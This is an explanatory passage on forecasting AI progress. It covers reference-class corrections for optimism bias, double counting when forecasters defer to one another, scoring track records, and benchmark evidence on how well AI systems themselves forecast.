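Multiplying forecast waiting times by a fixed factor can't fix forecasts that contradict each other. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives two more medians from the 2024 survey: 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first. Doubling both waits from 2024 gives 2060 and 2172, which widens the gap from 56 years to 112. Halving them gives 2033 and 2061, which narrows the gap to 28 years but leaves the dates in the wrong order.

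### Learning from finished projects

Planners in other fields correct for optimism by looking at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Tversky proposed this idea, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner finds a set of finished projects like the new one, works out how far each overran its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In 2004 Flyvbjerg used past rail projects to calculate adjustments for Britain's transport department. Planners who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40% to their estimate, and those who wanted an 80% chance had to add 57%.

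The UK Treasury's adjustments for optimism bias came from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects. For equipment and development projects, the category closest to software, planners initially add 54% to the time and 200% to the capital cost. A project planned to take 24 months and cost £10 million would therefore initially be forecast to take about 37 months and cost £30 million. Planners can reduce both adjustments, to as little as 10%, as they deal with the usual causes of overruns.

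These percentages come from public works, and there is no reason to expect them to fit AI. There are no finished AGI projects from which to calculate new ones. Forecasters can use other technologies, past AI milestones or mathematical problems instead, but their estimates depend heavily on which they choose. One Millennium problem was solved in 25 years, and then AI solved two within three months. Forecasters also still disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas a railway planner knows what the finished line will be.

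Some narrower forecasts already have known outcomes. Epoch AI's results for 2025 allow a small version of the calculation, dividing the actual gain on each benchmark by the gain the median forecaster expected. When a benchmark has two starting scores, the table uses the later one.

| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.56 |
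| FrontierMath | 16 points | 16.7 points | 1.04 |
| RE-Bench | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 1.35 |
| Cybench | 27 points | 47 points | 1.74 |

The median ratio is 1.06, so a forecaster who expects a benchmark to rise by 20 points should raise the forecast to about 21. The spread of the ratios matters far more, because an expected rise of 20 points could turn out to be 11 or 35. Five benchmarks from one year are a very small reference class, but they suggest that forecasters like these should widen their ranges before shifting them.

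### Whose forecast is it?

To prevent double counting, Clarke proposed that people without their own view of AI timelines should name the person they are relying on, instead of just saying "median 2040". One of Clarke's model answers is to admit having no independent view and no idea whom to trust. Clarke also advised anyone asking for another person's timeline to ask how that person arrived at it.

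A forecaster who has thought about the question can give both their independent impression and the forecast they would act on after considering other people's views. Someone might say, "My own reasoning points to 2034, but most people I respect say later, so I plan around 2038." Listeners can use 2034 if they want to add this person's evidence to their own, or 2038 if they just want the person's best forecast. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that the two numbers are hard to keep separate because each influences the other over time.

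Another commenter suggested studying how people defer by asking for someone's probability, showing them another person's, and asking again. Researchers could then compare the revised probability with the result of multiplying the two people's odds. If both think a milestone is 80% likely, each has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. This is right if each started at 50% and they found separate evidence, but if both got their 80% from the same report, they should stay at 80%.

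Grouping forecasts by source before averaging reduces this double counting. Suppose six forecasters rely on one report and say 2050, while two others worked separately and say 2032 and 2038. A plain average gives 2046, and counting the six as one forecast gives 2040. If the six each did some checking of their own, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 1.7 independent forecasts, and the average becomes 2042. The correction would move the date later if the popular report gave the earlier date. Grouping can also overcorrect, because treating people who checked a report carefully as copies of it discards what they learned.

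Organisers can protect independent views by collecting forecasts before participants discuss them. The Delphi method does this by asking experts the same questions over several rounds and showing them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study shows that the method is practical for AI, but it covered risks rather than timelines, and nobody can score the answers yet.

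Discussion can still improve AI forecasts, as it did when some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised their very low forecasts for the MATH benchmark. The organisers had recorded the earlier answers, so anyone could see which way discussion had moved the forecasts. No one seems to have tested whether naming sources or grouping forecasts makes AI timelines more accurate.

### When deferring makes sense

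Most people who need an AI forecast have no time to build one, and they would probably do worse if they tried. Individuals in the 2022 tournament were much less accurate than the group's median, so someone who ignores other people's forecasts to keep an independent view may end up with a much less accurate forecast.

It is best to defer to people who have a good record on the same kind of question. An engineer's judgement about a bridge deserves trust because engineers soon find out which bridges stand. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects, so it should count for less on AI. But a forecast of AI's economic effects also depends on regulation and how fast businesses adopt new tools, and experts on AI capabilities have no proven record on either.

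People can also become experts in a field because of beliefs they already hold, as may be the case with AGI researchers. A commenter on Clarke's post cites a survey in which about 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents.

Adopting an expert's date also makes a forecast harder to update. Someone who replaces their own reasoning with that date may become more accurate that day, but no longer knows which news should change it and has to go back to the expert after every new model. One sensible compromise is to argue from one's own reasoning, so that others can learn from it, but make decisions using a forecast that also accounts for other people's views.

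### Keeping a complete record

A forecast needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Strict rules prevent arguments later but can change what the question measures. For example, Metaculus's question about Millennium problems requires a journal to publish the proof, so a correct proof posted online doesn't count, even if everyone agrees that AI solved the problem.

The record should also show when people made the forecast. AI Impacts collected its survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. A reader who counted from publication would think the 2042 date was 16 years away, although the respondents had said 18.

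A track record should include ordinary forecasts as well as striking ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately logs the "loudest" public predictions. By early September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. This 20% success rate can help readers decide how far to trust a dramatic headline, but like other lists of bold predictions, the ledger is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

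*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a better design. In each of five areas, including video, game design and mathematics, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks, four easier and one harder. If it did eight or more, the forecaster was probably too pessimistic, since that would occur only about 2% of the time if the probabilities were right and the tasks independent. The real chance is higher because AI tends to advance on many tasks together. Still, unlike a list of bold predictions, this small set can reveal an error in either direction.

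Publishing only a median hides both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts. A reader who sees only how much the experts' medians differ therefore misses about half of the uncertainty.

Forecasters should also record what a simple trend line predicts, so that they can check whether their judgement improved the forecast. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted 3.4 hours, while a doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. If the result is above about 4.7 hours, the trend line will be closer in proportional terms. But a slower trend would have matched the experts' forecast, so forecasters have to choose the trend before seeing the result.

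Researchers have tested this correction on AI forecasts more than most of the others, but mainly to find errors, as in the 2022 tournament. Records need to include several kinds of question. In the yearly surveys by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so no single adjustment would have made all three accurate.

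### Can AI systems do better?

An AI system can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, which makes it easier to keep a full record. By mid-2026 the best systems could compete with skilled people on questions such as who would win an election. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the Forecasting Research Institute's result from its own benchmark. In the spring, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The gap was not statistically significant, and it had been 20 points a year earlier. Professionals had won every such comparison up to then, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, two people finished ahead of an AI from the company Preseen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters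 Are Here*.

Some of this skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price, while none clearly beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. Anyone who averages a market price with an AI forecast copied from it counts the market twice.

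The systems look much weaker on scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested six models on results that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance. When predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

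When Wu and colleagues asked for dates, all six models tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, with 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting the models search for earlier research helped but didn't remove the problem.

Part of this lateness is probably because only events that had already happened were included. If 100 possible advances were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a good forecaster would give a median of five years for each. After two years, about 20 would have arrived, taking one year on average. A researcher who checked only those 20 would find the forecasts four years too late on average, even though the forecaster made no mistake, because the 80 slower advances wouldn't be in the sample yet.

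Wu and colleagues also asked some questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, which avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, they asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but it fits the wider record. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and AI solved one in September.

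People did better than GPT-4o when Wu and colleagues gave both the same background material on 100 advances in AI. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and their predicted dates were closer to the actual ones. But the advances had already happened, and although participants were supposed to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

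Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't work as a correction, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived by 2030 is more precise, but in tests the institute had run about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

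Long-run forecasts by AI systems are as hard to score as anyone else's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The 10% in its title matches the median that Portfolio gives for researchers in the 2024 survey. The models had probably learned from many of the same arguments as the researchers, and perhaps from earlier surveys. If the models' errors are as correlated as those Spiro measured, all 241 together provide about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasters.
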